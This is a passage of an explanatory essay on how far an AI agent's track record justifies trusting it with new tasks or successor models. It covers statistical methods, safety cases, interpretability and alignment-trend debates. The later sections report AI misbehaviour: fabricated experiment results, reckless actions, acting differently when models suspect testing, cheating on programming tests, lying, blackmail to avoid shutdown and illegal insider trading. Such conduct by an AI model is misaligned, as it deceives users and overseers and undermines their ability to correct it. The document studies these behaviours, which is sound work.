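Insurers have a rule of thumb that leads to the same conclusion. Longley-Cook describes 1,082 claims as a common standard for "full" credibility, when insurers can rely on the data alone. With that many claims, there is a 90% chance that the observed number is within 5% of the expected number. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would need more than a million tasks to produce 1,082 failures.

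### Discounting old data by a power

Statisticians who design clinical trials sometimes want to borrow patients from an earlier trial, for example to enlarge a small control group. The earlier patients may have differed in age or in the care they received, so counting them in full would be risky. One solution is the power prior, which weakens the old data before combining them with the new:

updated belief ∝ starting belief × (likelihood of old data)^a × likelihood of new data

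The likelihood is the probability of seeing those data at a given failure rate q, and the power a is between 0 and 1. Setting a to 1 counts the old data in full, and setting it to 0 discards them. The likelihood of N clean tasks is (1 − q)^N, and raising it to the power a gives (1 − q)^(aN), the likelihood of aN clean tasks. With a = 0.1, the refund agent's 3,000 refunds count as 300 disputed charges, and the 3/N rule puts its failure rate on disputes below 1%.

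The method is simple enough to explain to a manager or a regulator, who can then argue about the value of a. But if a is fixed, the credit for the old record grows without limit. With a = 0.1, three million clean refunds would count as 300,000 disputes, even though the agent has never settled one. In the correlation example with r = 0.9, the old record was worth 196 new tasks, equivalent to a = 0.065. Even an unlimited record would have been worth only 213, so a would have to shrink as the old record grew.

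Some versions of the power prior estimate a from how well the old and new results agree. That helps when both contain plenty of successes and failures, but much less when neither contains any failures, because a short run of disputes without a failure agrees with the refund record whether or not the system has a rare fault.

### When the new setting is probably no worse

Often an assessor can't specify a correlation but has good reason to think the new work is no harder than the old. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate what such a belief is worth. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but 14% of winter driving scenarios involve adverse conditions, compared with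 9% in summer.

The assessor states three beliefs:

- 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios
- 80% confidence that the same is true in summer
- 90% confidence that its summer failure probability is no higher than its winter one

The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Many different priors fit the three beliefs, and nobody has grounds for choosing between them. Conservative Bayesian inference, the approach behind the confidence horizon, updates all of them on the clean driving and reports the lowest answer:

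guaranteed confidence = lowest value, over all priors that fit the beliefs, of P(summer failure probability ≤ 1/1,000, given the clean record in both seasons)

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 clean summer ones. The benefit then levels off.

We can see why in the worst case, which Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) worked out for beliefs of this form in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. With the numbers above, the worst case divides the assessor's belief among four possibilities. The last column shows how much of the belief in each remains after 1,000 clean scenarios in winter and 200 in summer.

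| Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Belief at the start | Belief after the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 85% |
| just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4% |
| zero | just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11% |
| fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |

Clean winter driving is evidence against the second row, where the car is dangerous in both seasons, but it can't be evidence against the third, where the car is perfect in winter and dangerous in summer. Only summer driving can make the third row less likely, however long the winter record becomes.

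The guaranteed confidence here is 85%, as the first row shows. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 90% for the same case, which looks too high. The four possibilities in the table satisfy all three of the assessor's beliefs, and a guarantee has to hold for every prior that satisfies them. The exchange rate changes less. Under the 2021 formula, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones instead of 120, so an old scenario is still worth between an eighth and a sixth of a new one.

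A much longer winter record can even lower the guarantee. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios and no summer driving, the formula gives 72%, below the 80% the assessor started with. The long clean run raises the assessor's belief that the car is perfect in winter from 10% to about 28%, and in the worst case a car that is perfect in winter is dangerous in summer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* and describe such a record as "too good to be true".

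Most people would find it absurd to trust a car less because it did so well in winter. That reaction assumes that good performance in winter doesn't make bad performance in summer more likely, which is probably reasonable for cars. But the assessor has to state this assumption before the method can use it, and it is less obvious for an AI that its developer has tuned very heavily for one kind of task.

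### When a new model takes over

The same mathematics applies when the setting stays the same and the system changes. Zhao and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has just completed the 69 million fatality-free miles that, as we saw, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would require. If its developer then replaces the software, the new version may need clean miles of its own before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

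| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| Certain | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. The old version needed only 69 million miles in total, fewer than the new version needs in the last row, because design evidence justified the assessor's initial 90% confidence in it. In this calculation, the new version has no design evidence of its own, and the assessor trusts it only through the belief that it is no worse than the old one. If engineers have examined the new version as carefully as the old one, the assessor can add that as a separate belief, and the requirement may fall.

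The formula also applies to the refund agent. Suppose its owner was 90% confident at the start that the old model failed at most once in 100,000 refunds, and has since seen it process 3,000 refunds without a failure. The vendor now replaces the model, and the owner wants 95% confidence that the new one fails at most once in 1,000 refunds.

| Belief that the new model is no worse | Clean refunds the new model needs |
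|---|---|
| 99% | none |
| 95% | about 240 |
| 90% | about 950 |
| 80% | about 1,760 |

With no prior beliefs and no credit for the old record, the 3/N rule would require about 3,000. The old record is therefore useful in every row, but how much new evidence is needed depends heavily on a belief that few owners could state to the nearest 5%.

AI developers often replace their models every few months. If the shop handles 3,000 refunds a year and its model changes every four months, each model handles about 1,000. An owner who is 90% sure of each upgrade would reach the required confidence in a model just before the developer replaced it, and one who is 80% sure would never reach it.

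Doubts also accumulate over several upgrades. If the owner is 95% confident that each new model is no worse than the one before, then after four upgrades the owner is guaranteed only 80% confidence that the latest model is no worse than the original. A record from a year or two ago can lose most of its value this way, even if nobody seriously doubted any single upgrade.

The owner can recover some of the loss by running the new model on the old requests. The shop still has all 3,000 and knows the correct outcome of each, so a test without real payments might take an afternoon. The test would miss problems that depend on how customers respond to the new model, and the requests may be out of date. Even so, it would provide direct evidence about the new model, unlike the old model's successes.

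Even a short test can rule out the worst possibilities. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies a replacement for a safety system such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that it fails every time. Ten tests without a failure lower that rate to 0.5%, and 1,000 lower it to about 0.1%.

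It then stops improving, since these beliefs give no reason to think that either system is better than one in 1,000. To go lower, the assessor needs some confidence that the old system was much better than that or had no faults at all. Such confidence may be realistic for a simple reactor shutdown system, but it would be very hard to defend for a language model.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a seemingly cautious shortcut can overstate how good a new system is. An assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one might use their beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands. After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the shortcut gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, while the worst case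 consistent with the assessor's certainty is 26 in a million.

This happens because an improvement may turn a very bad system, which tests would quickly have exposed, into a moderately bad one that can pass a long series of them. A clean test record is then weaker evidence that the new system is good, even though the improvement makes the system better in every case.

### What proven-in-use rules demand

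Safety engineers call an argument from past operation "proven in use", and industrial standards have long set strict rules for it. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a past record only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They call this too severe, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically, and the old evidence remains relevant even if it is worth a little less.

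The standards also require long records. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes the requirements in the 2003 and 2009 editions, which grade safety functions from level 1, the least demanding, to level 4.

- For level 1, IEC 61508 required 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure.
- For levels 3 and 4, the European railway standard EN 50129 recommended a million hours, at least two years of experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed records of even minor changes.

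A single machine would need 34 years to run for 300,000 hours. A hundred copies of an AI agent working day and night could do it in about four months, but extra copies would not shorten the two years, so that requirement would be harder to meet. Schäbe and Braband add that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. By that rule, an agent whose model changes every four months would never be proven in use at the higher levels.

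They apply the rules to two well-known accidents. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. By their rough estimate, the machines had run for 50,000 hours before the first accident, a sixth of what level 1 required. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to become that fast, so the operational profile became more dangerous as they became more skilled.

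The other accident destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where by one count it worked without error on all 116 missions. Because of that record, the developers reduced testing. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways more than Ariane 4, which produced a number too large for the software to convert, and both the main and the backup computer crashed. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because none would have reached that acceleration.

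A strict rule would have rejected the Ariane argument immediately, while a discount would have rejected it only if somebody had doubted that the new flight path was no worse for the software. The best reason for strict rules is that they don't depend on anyone having the right doubt. But they also discard records that deserve some weight, and under them developers of AI systems that change constantly could hardly ever use a track record.

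Other regulators allow more credit for past experience. Littlewood and colleagues mention the US Food and Drug Administration, which has a simplified route for a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Neither principle specifies how sure the assessor must be of the equivalence, or how much new testing should compensate for any doubt.

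All of these rules assume that the record is good enough to use. Schäbe and Braband want every failure and every hour of use recorded, and the circumstances of use must be typical. The record also needs to distinguish kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. If the log doesn't separate needless interventions from missed dangers, it can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be a log that doesn't distinguish refusing a valid refund from paying a fraudulent one.

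### Where the discount comes from

Every method so far needs a number that the old record can't supply: the correlation r, the power a, or the confidence that the new situation is no worse. A critic can fairly ask whether the mathematics only makes a guess look respectable.

People are not good at guessing such numbers. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) reviews research showing that simply asking experts for a probability does not produce an accurate one. Experts stay too close to earlier estimates and give too much weight to memorable events. Some also have a stake in the answer, as a vendor does when asked whether its latest model is an improvement.

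The numbers can often come from evidence. Researchers can estimate r by testing many agents on both kinds of task. For the "no worse" belief, Salako and colleagues recommend looking at how often similar changes turned out badly. For example, if 3 of the last 40 upgrades to comparable agents raised the failure rate, a sensible starting point is a probability of about 92% that the next one won't.

They also explain why some changes justify more confidence than others. A system built by better methods is likely to be better, but a good process can still occasionally produce a poor system. Fixing a known defect is stronger evidence, though fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Adding an independent safety check is the strongest. If the check can only block harmful actions, any failure that happens with it would also have happened without it, so the probability of failure can't rise. Even then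 some doubt remains, because added safety devices have occasionally made systems less safe.

Code that blocks payments above the original order amount would therefore justify very high confidence that the refund agent is no worse on overpayments. A better training process for a new model would justify less confidence, because it is the first and weakest kind of evidence.

Even a rough number is useful if people can see how much depends on it. If the owner learns that 99% confidence means no new tests and 80% means about 1,760, they know which question to investigate. They wouldn't learn this from an informal argument that the new model is "basically the same but better."

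The same flexibility makes the method easy to abuse. Salako and colleagues show that slightly different ways of writing down a belief in improvement can support quite different claims, and they call it unethical to pick whichever gives the most favourable result. The word "conservative" can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that an assessment is conservative only relative to a particular claim, set of beliefs and statistical model. The guarantee may not hold if the beliefs are false.

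That is a serious problem when a vendor offers a more capable model with new powers. Suppose the new refund agent can also close accounts. Unlike an extra safety check, which can only remove ways to fail, this power adds them. The old agent could never close the wrong account, so the new one can't be better in that respect and could easily be worse. The owner shouldn't claim 95% or even 50% confidence that the whole system is no worse than the old one.

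Relying on a correlation measured on earlier agents is not much safer, because it describes how skills went together in those agents, and a more capable model may have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The existing theory also doesn't cover the full problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. They leave for future work the case where both change at once, as commonly happens when an AI is upgraded.

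The owner can still divide the job by task. The 3,000 refunds count toward trusting the new model with refunds, at a discount for the change of model. They count less toward disputed charges, by an amount based on a measured correlation. They don't count toward closing accounts, so the owner needs direct tests, a limit on what the agent can do, or some other reason to trust it. The formula for a replaced system can also give the old record no weight. If initial confidence in the old model is 90%, the guarantee drops to zero once confidence that the new model is no worse falls to 10%, however many clean tasks the old model completed.

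## The case for trusting reasons rather than records

Confidence horizons, credibility weights and discounts are all ways of working out how much new use a system's record can support. Some safety engineers would instead give a system more to do only when somebody can explain why it will behave well in the new work, and they would use the record to check that explanation.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects confidence bootstrapping, in which each incident-free stage of operation justifies a larger one. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman argues that expanding operation because nothing has gone wrong so far exposes other road users to undue risk. In the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman rejects three versions of the idea: adding up miles, releasing cars in phases, and arguing that a car is "probably perfect", meaning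 it probably has no dangerous faults.

A company that removes the safety driver to find out whether its car is safe puts the public at risk before it knows the answer, and it may learn that the car is dangerous only when somebody gets hurt. The bootstrapping calculation partly supports the objection, since a large expansion is justified only if most of the confidence was there before the record began.

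Koopman would have developers strengthen the safety case rather than accumulate more miles. But Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that developers will still be quite uncertain about safety when they decide whether to release a car. They would allow release if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety and the developer has tested as far as is practical, followed sound engineering standards, and committed to monitoring the cars and fixing the problems it finds. They also require a strong safety culture, which means a developer can't justify a low initial standard by promising that later updates will fix the bugs.

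Rare hazards can leave a lot of doubt even after a very large test without incidents. Suppose a developer records 100 million miles of driving, uses them to simulate 10 billion more, and then completes 10 million test miles without an incident. Suppose also that there are 50 kinds of hazard, each of which turns up once every 100 million miles. The recorded driving will probably miss about 18 of them, and the simulation may well lack them too. On average, one of those 18 will turn up about every 5.5 million miles.

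### How a safety case uses near misses

ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it doesn't pay the wrong person. That claim would rest on more specific ones that each need their own evidence, for example that the agent checks the customer's identity before every payment and that the check catches impostors.

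The owner then needs to find out if a claim stops being true. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians might be acceptable or terrible, depending on what the car's other sensors pick up, so the miss rate means little until the safety case sets a threshold.

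The owner could set a limit on how often the agent skips the identity check. A skipped check that does no harm is a near miss, and under this indicator it counts against the safety case even though the payment was correct.

Near misses are useful because they are usually much more common than accidents. Suppose one skipped check in 100 leads to a wrong payment, and wrong payments have no other cause. An owner who counts only wrong payments needs about 300,000 refunds without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once in 100,000. An owner who counts skipped checks instead can show the same thing with 3,000 refunds in which none was skipped. This hundredfold reduction depends on having the right explanation of how wrong payments happen. If the agent can also pay the wrong person by misreading an order number, 3,000 refunds with no skipped checks don't show how often it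 does that.

Indicators can also reveal a danger that doesn't show up in a clean record. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which people gradually loosen safeguards to get better performance and see no harm result. In their made-up example, an aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along a runway. One safeguard disconnects the network if the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. To free the runway sooner, operators let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, and then also delay the emergency brakes.

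After both changes, the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway is about 1 in 4,000 per trip, 15 times the approved level, but there is still about a 79% chance of completing 1,000 trips without an overrun. The indicator reacts much faster. The safety case allows the disconnection safeguard to fail at most twice in ten trips, and in the example it fails four times when failures are counted by the original rule.

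A safety case covers only the use and environment it describes, so it has to be revisited whenever either is widened. This helps when an owner wants to move an AI from refunds to disputed charges, because someone has to write down what is different. It is harder to see how a developer would write a safety case for a general-purpose AI that people can use for almost anything. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the standard definition is broken even for cars, since public roads are a changing and incompletely defined environment.

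### When findings carry over to a new setting

Statisticians have a theory of when results from one setting apply in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this transportability and begin with a medical trial in Los Angeles. Doctors want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the doctors can weight the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

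For failures, this is the same sum over kinds of task that gave the bound on the refund agent's wider job, but with measured failure rates instead of bounds.

Suppose the refund agent had made mistakes on 30 of its 3,000 refunds, or 1%, instead of none. Its owner now wants to use it in a second shop, which sells glassware.

| Reason for refund | Past requests | Mistakes | Failure rate | Share in the glassware shop |
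|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted goods | 2,400 | 12 | 0.5% | 30% |
| Damaged goods | 450 | 9 | 2% | 50% |
| Lost parcels | 150 | 9 | 6% | 20% |

The expected failure rate in the new shop is 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.35%, more than double the rate in the old shop, although the agent is as good as before. About half of those failures come from lost parcels, for which the owner has only 150 past cases.

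Reweighting can correct for a change in how common each type of case is, but it can't supply results for a type that nobody has observed, such as the flight path that destroyed the first Ariane 5. If a tenth of the glassware shop's requests concerned gift cards, which the agent has never handled, and the rest were split as in the table, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.1%, if the agent failed none of the gift card requests, to 12.1%, if it failed all of them.

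Reweighting can also mislead when the owner sorts cases by the wrong characteristic. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skills don't themselves affect how the treatment works, but they differ between Los Angeles and New York, and the researchers can't tell why from the data on skills. If skills differ only because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the researchers should leave the Los Angeles result alone. If skills differ because New Yorkers are older, they should reweight it.

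A refund agent's owner could make this mistake by reweighting the agent's record by the length of customers' messages. In the old shop, the agent might fail more often on long messages because customers with complicated problems write more. If messages in the new shop are long only because the web form has more boxes, the reweighted record would predict too many failures.

Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether results from one setting can be applied to another depends on causes, which we can't learn from statistics alone. Someone has to know which mechanisms the two settings share. If there is no reason to think they share any, the old results provide no information about the new setting.

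### The extrapolator's circle

That requirement leads to a puzzle that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, explains it. People rely on findings from elsewhere when they can't fully study the setting they care about. To justify this, they need to know that the two settings are alike in the ways that matter. But learning that seems to require studying the new setting well enough that they would no longer need the old findings.

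The refund agent's owner is in this position. To know that the agent handles disputed charges the same way it handles refunds, the owner apparently has to watch it handle disputed charges, and by then the owner no longer needs the refund record.

One response is to assume that the settings are alike until someone finds a difference. Steel finds this unsatisfactory because the less people know about a setting, the fewer differences they know of. Under that assumption, an owner who has never looked closely at a disputed charge would have the fewest reasons to hesitate.

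Steel proposes comparing mechanisms one stage at a time. For example, aflatoxins are poisons that cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. They couldn't ethically feed aflatoxins to people, so they needed to know which animal was the better guide. They found that all three species process the poison similarly at first, but in the next stage only mice neutralise it very effectively. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole path from poison to cancer in humans.

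This avoids the circularity because the researchers had to compare only the stages where an important difference was likely. The refund agent's owner could do something similar. Refunds and disputed charges both require the agent to find the right order, read the shop's policy and calculate an amount. Disputes also require it to apply the card company's rules on evidence. The owner could use logs to check that the shared stages work the same way, then test the unfamiliar stage on old disputes without moving any money.

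The comparison fails if someone overlooks an important difference. Widening an AI's use can also change the situation. Steel describes an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone benefited. Then the tighter schedule made it worthwhile for landowners to rent harvesting machines, and poorer villagers lost wages. Similarly, customers might file far more disputes once they learn that an AI settles them in seconds.

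### What could count as a mechanism in an AI model

People can read how some parts of an AI agent work. The code that blocks a payment above the original order amount treats refunds and disputed charges the same way, and a programmer can confirm this in minutes. The language model is much harder to explain, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody designed the steps it takes.

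Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text is the most convenient evidence of how they reach a decision. However, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of one of Anthropic's safety assessments, points out that monitoring this text misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Developers can also argue from how they trained a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its expectations of a model partly on training incentives and experience with earlier models, so even a developer's explanation can rest partly on a track record.

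Interpretability research tries to examine the mechanism directly by working out what the numbers inside a model represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal state into words. One copy of the model learns to describe the state in a short text, and another learns to reconstruct the state from that text alone. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the text contains information about the state. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, with no explicit reward for a faithful description, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

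Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes an early version of the model rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game. The model proposed two strategies and reported that "in my runs" the second won decisively, but it had no tools for running code and had not run either one. The translation of its internal state when it made this claim described it as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

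The transcript alone proved that the result was false. The translation added evidence that the model had not simply lost track of what it had done, since its internal state seemed to reflect that the runs never happened. This matters when deciding whether to give the model wider work, because better record-keeping might prevent honest confusion but would not stop a tendency to make things up. In June, Anthropic had reported a similar finding about Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal while its internal state indicated that it recognised them as transgressive.

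The example does not show how often the model fabricates results, because Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. It also doesn't show whether the released version has the same tendency. A Claude model carried out the investigation, and Claude sorted the findings before humans reviewed them. The outside critique of the Opus 4.8 assessment warned that when evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

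Another transcript in the system card shows how an explanation can weaken a good record. Over many simulated months, the model talked to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and encouraging contact with friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the translations repeatedly described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring. If the model behaved well because it thought it was being scored, its good conduct might not carry over to real users. But it might equally have noticed that the scenario was artificial and behaved well for other reasons.

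Researchers can investigate this by changing the model's internal state and observing how its behaviour changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, while most other results changed little. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave somewhat worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, even in real use. Mowshowitz remarks that it shouldn't be so difficult to find out which explanation is right.

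Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns it found in Mythos 5.1 a sign of significant misalignment. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't identify the mechanism that produces good behaviour. For a safety case, an owner would need to know what makes the model honest about refunds and whether the same mechanism operates when it settles a dispute. Nothing in these assessments comes close to showing that. At present, interpretability is more useful for finding reasons to distrust a model than for justifying its wider use.

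### Why explanations need a record too

Defenders of track records reply that careful explanations have often been wrong, and that people usually discover this by operating the system. An official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail.

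They include that possibility in the estimate of risk:

chance of an accident on the next use ≤ P × q₁ + (1 − P) × q₂

P is the assessor's confidence that the safety argument is correct, q₁ is the highest accident probability the argument allows, and q₂ is the highest plausible accident probability if the argument is wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of an argument that an aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. If the argument is wrong, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. The overall bound is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed maximum.

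Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, but raising confidence in the argument to 99.9% would cut the bound to about one in a million. This supports Koopman's emphasis on reasons, because only better reasons or stronger safeguards can reduce the risk before a system has any record.

It also shows why reasons are not enough. Some doubt about a complex system always remains, and safe operation gradually reduces it. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80% confident that accidents happen at most once in 100,000 uses. After about 1,000 uses without an accident, the assessor can put the risk on the next use below one in 10,000, even allowing for the 20% chance that the argument is wrong.

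The Mythos 5.1 assessment rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so observed behaviour overrode its earlier confidence.

Koopman and Bishop's group therefore both accept starting with a small number of vehicles and want the operator to investigate near misses as well as accidents. They disagree about what a month without either shows. Bishop and colleagues would count it as evidence for a larger fleet the next month, with the size depending on their prior confidence. Koopman would want to know whether the safety case still held and whether it covered the roads where the extra cars would drive.

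## The case that today's good behaviour is evidence about stronger AI

The refund agent's owner wants to extend trust from one job to another, or from one model to the next. Some AI researchers look much further ahead and think the mostly good conduct of today's language models is evidence that far more capable AI, eventually much smarter than people, can behave well too. They usually call such conduct alignment, meaning that an AI tries to carry out the intentions of the people entitled to instruct it.

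Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an overview from early 2026, reports that some AI safety researchers have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. That is still a very large risk, so the new estimate is optimistic only compared with earlier fears.

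### Why language models changed some minds

In the 2010s, many leading AI systems learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nothing in that process taught it what people value. People could reasonably fear that a more powerful system of this kind would pursue whatever its reward happened to encourage.

Language models begin by learning to predict huge amounts of human writing, so they pick up concepts such as honesty and harm before anyone trains them for particular tasks. A speaker in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* used to see game-playing systems as strong evidence that strategic ability can develop without moral ability. The speaker still thinks it can, but now believes that the most efficient way to build strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, and that this makes alignment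 much easier. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes an earlier version of this argument, in which machines can learn to recognise faces even though nobody can write exact rules for doing it, so perhaps they can learn human preferences too.

An AI can understand what people want without doing it, so Garriga-Alonso also relies on evidence about conduct. In one experiment, a simulated trading agent received an inside tip about a merger and, with its colleagues pressing for results, traded on it illegally. Misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso argues that the agent had been guessing what its managers wanted and had no secret aim of its own.

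Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Barnett used to repeat arguments like Bostrom's but now thinks language models don't fit them. Barnett says these models are already general AIs and that they do what people want, rather than pretending to until they are powerful enough to stop.

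The models are clearly general, since a single one can write software, explain a contract and plan a holiday. It is much harder to show that they are not just pretending to behave well, because a model that was pretending would behave the same way. Optimists point to the reasoning that models write out before they act. Garriga-Alonso argues that models were not clever enough to keep a plot out of this text, and that nobody had found a model planning a takeover in it.

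### What the trend data show

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives the most specific evidence that newer models behave better. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was "pretty nervous" in early 2025, when the latest models had gone through much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and several behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 frequently lied, and most of these models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

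Leike's main measure of improvement is automated auditing. Researchers give an AI auditor a scenario, such as one where the model being tested is about to be shut down and can prevent this only by letting people come to harm. The auditor tries to get the model to misbehave, and another AI judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

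Anthropic also created training data to stop its models from turning against the organisation they work for, as in the blackmail tests. Leike reports that the rate of this behaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and remained at that level in January 2026.

That is rapid progress, but it covers only six months, and Leike calls the auditing measure very imperfect. Other measures were less favourable. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 impossible programming tasks, the model cheated in 35% of cases despite instructions to report the problem instead.

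Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, describes the same trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He writes that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written rules. The graphs illustrate his intuitions and contain no data.

The trend toward better behaviour is better evidence that developers' methods work than that intelligence itself makes models behave well. The models that worried Leike in early 2025 were very capable, and behaviour improved after developers worked on it. Leike also notes that it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. The trend therefore supports trust in a future model only if those methods still work on it.

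### Room to fail and try again

Garriga-Alonso thinks developers will have many chances to align a powerful AI, not just one as people used to fear, because no new model will be so far ahead that it could take over. New models need enormous investment, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth. Developers can then use each model to help supervise the one after it.

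Leike has a plan that depends on this. Developers would build an AI that does alignment research as well as people do, and that they can trust to do it. They would not need to align a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any person. Human experts could check the AI's research because it would be in their own field. If people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, this AI could too.

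Barak is less confident that AI researchers can take over so neatly. Barak expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, with AI as an assistant, and points out that companies will keep giving AI riskier work in the meantime.

The plan also depends on people noticing when the research is wrong. One critic told Leike that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake. Leike agreed this was a concern, but expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time.

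### Barak's four scenarios

Critics of the four fake graphs objected that good behaviour in tests might not reflect what models are really like. Barak replied by distinguishing two degrees of misalignment. A somewhat misaligned model tries to do its task but does something related instead, such as finding a loophole or giving a confident answer when it isn't sure. A completely misaligned model secretly pursues long-term goals that have nothing to do with the task. Barak then sketched four ways observed and actual alignment might develop.

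| Scenario | As models become more capable | What tests and monitoring show |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alignment improves, but more slowly than the stakes rise | Roughly the truth |
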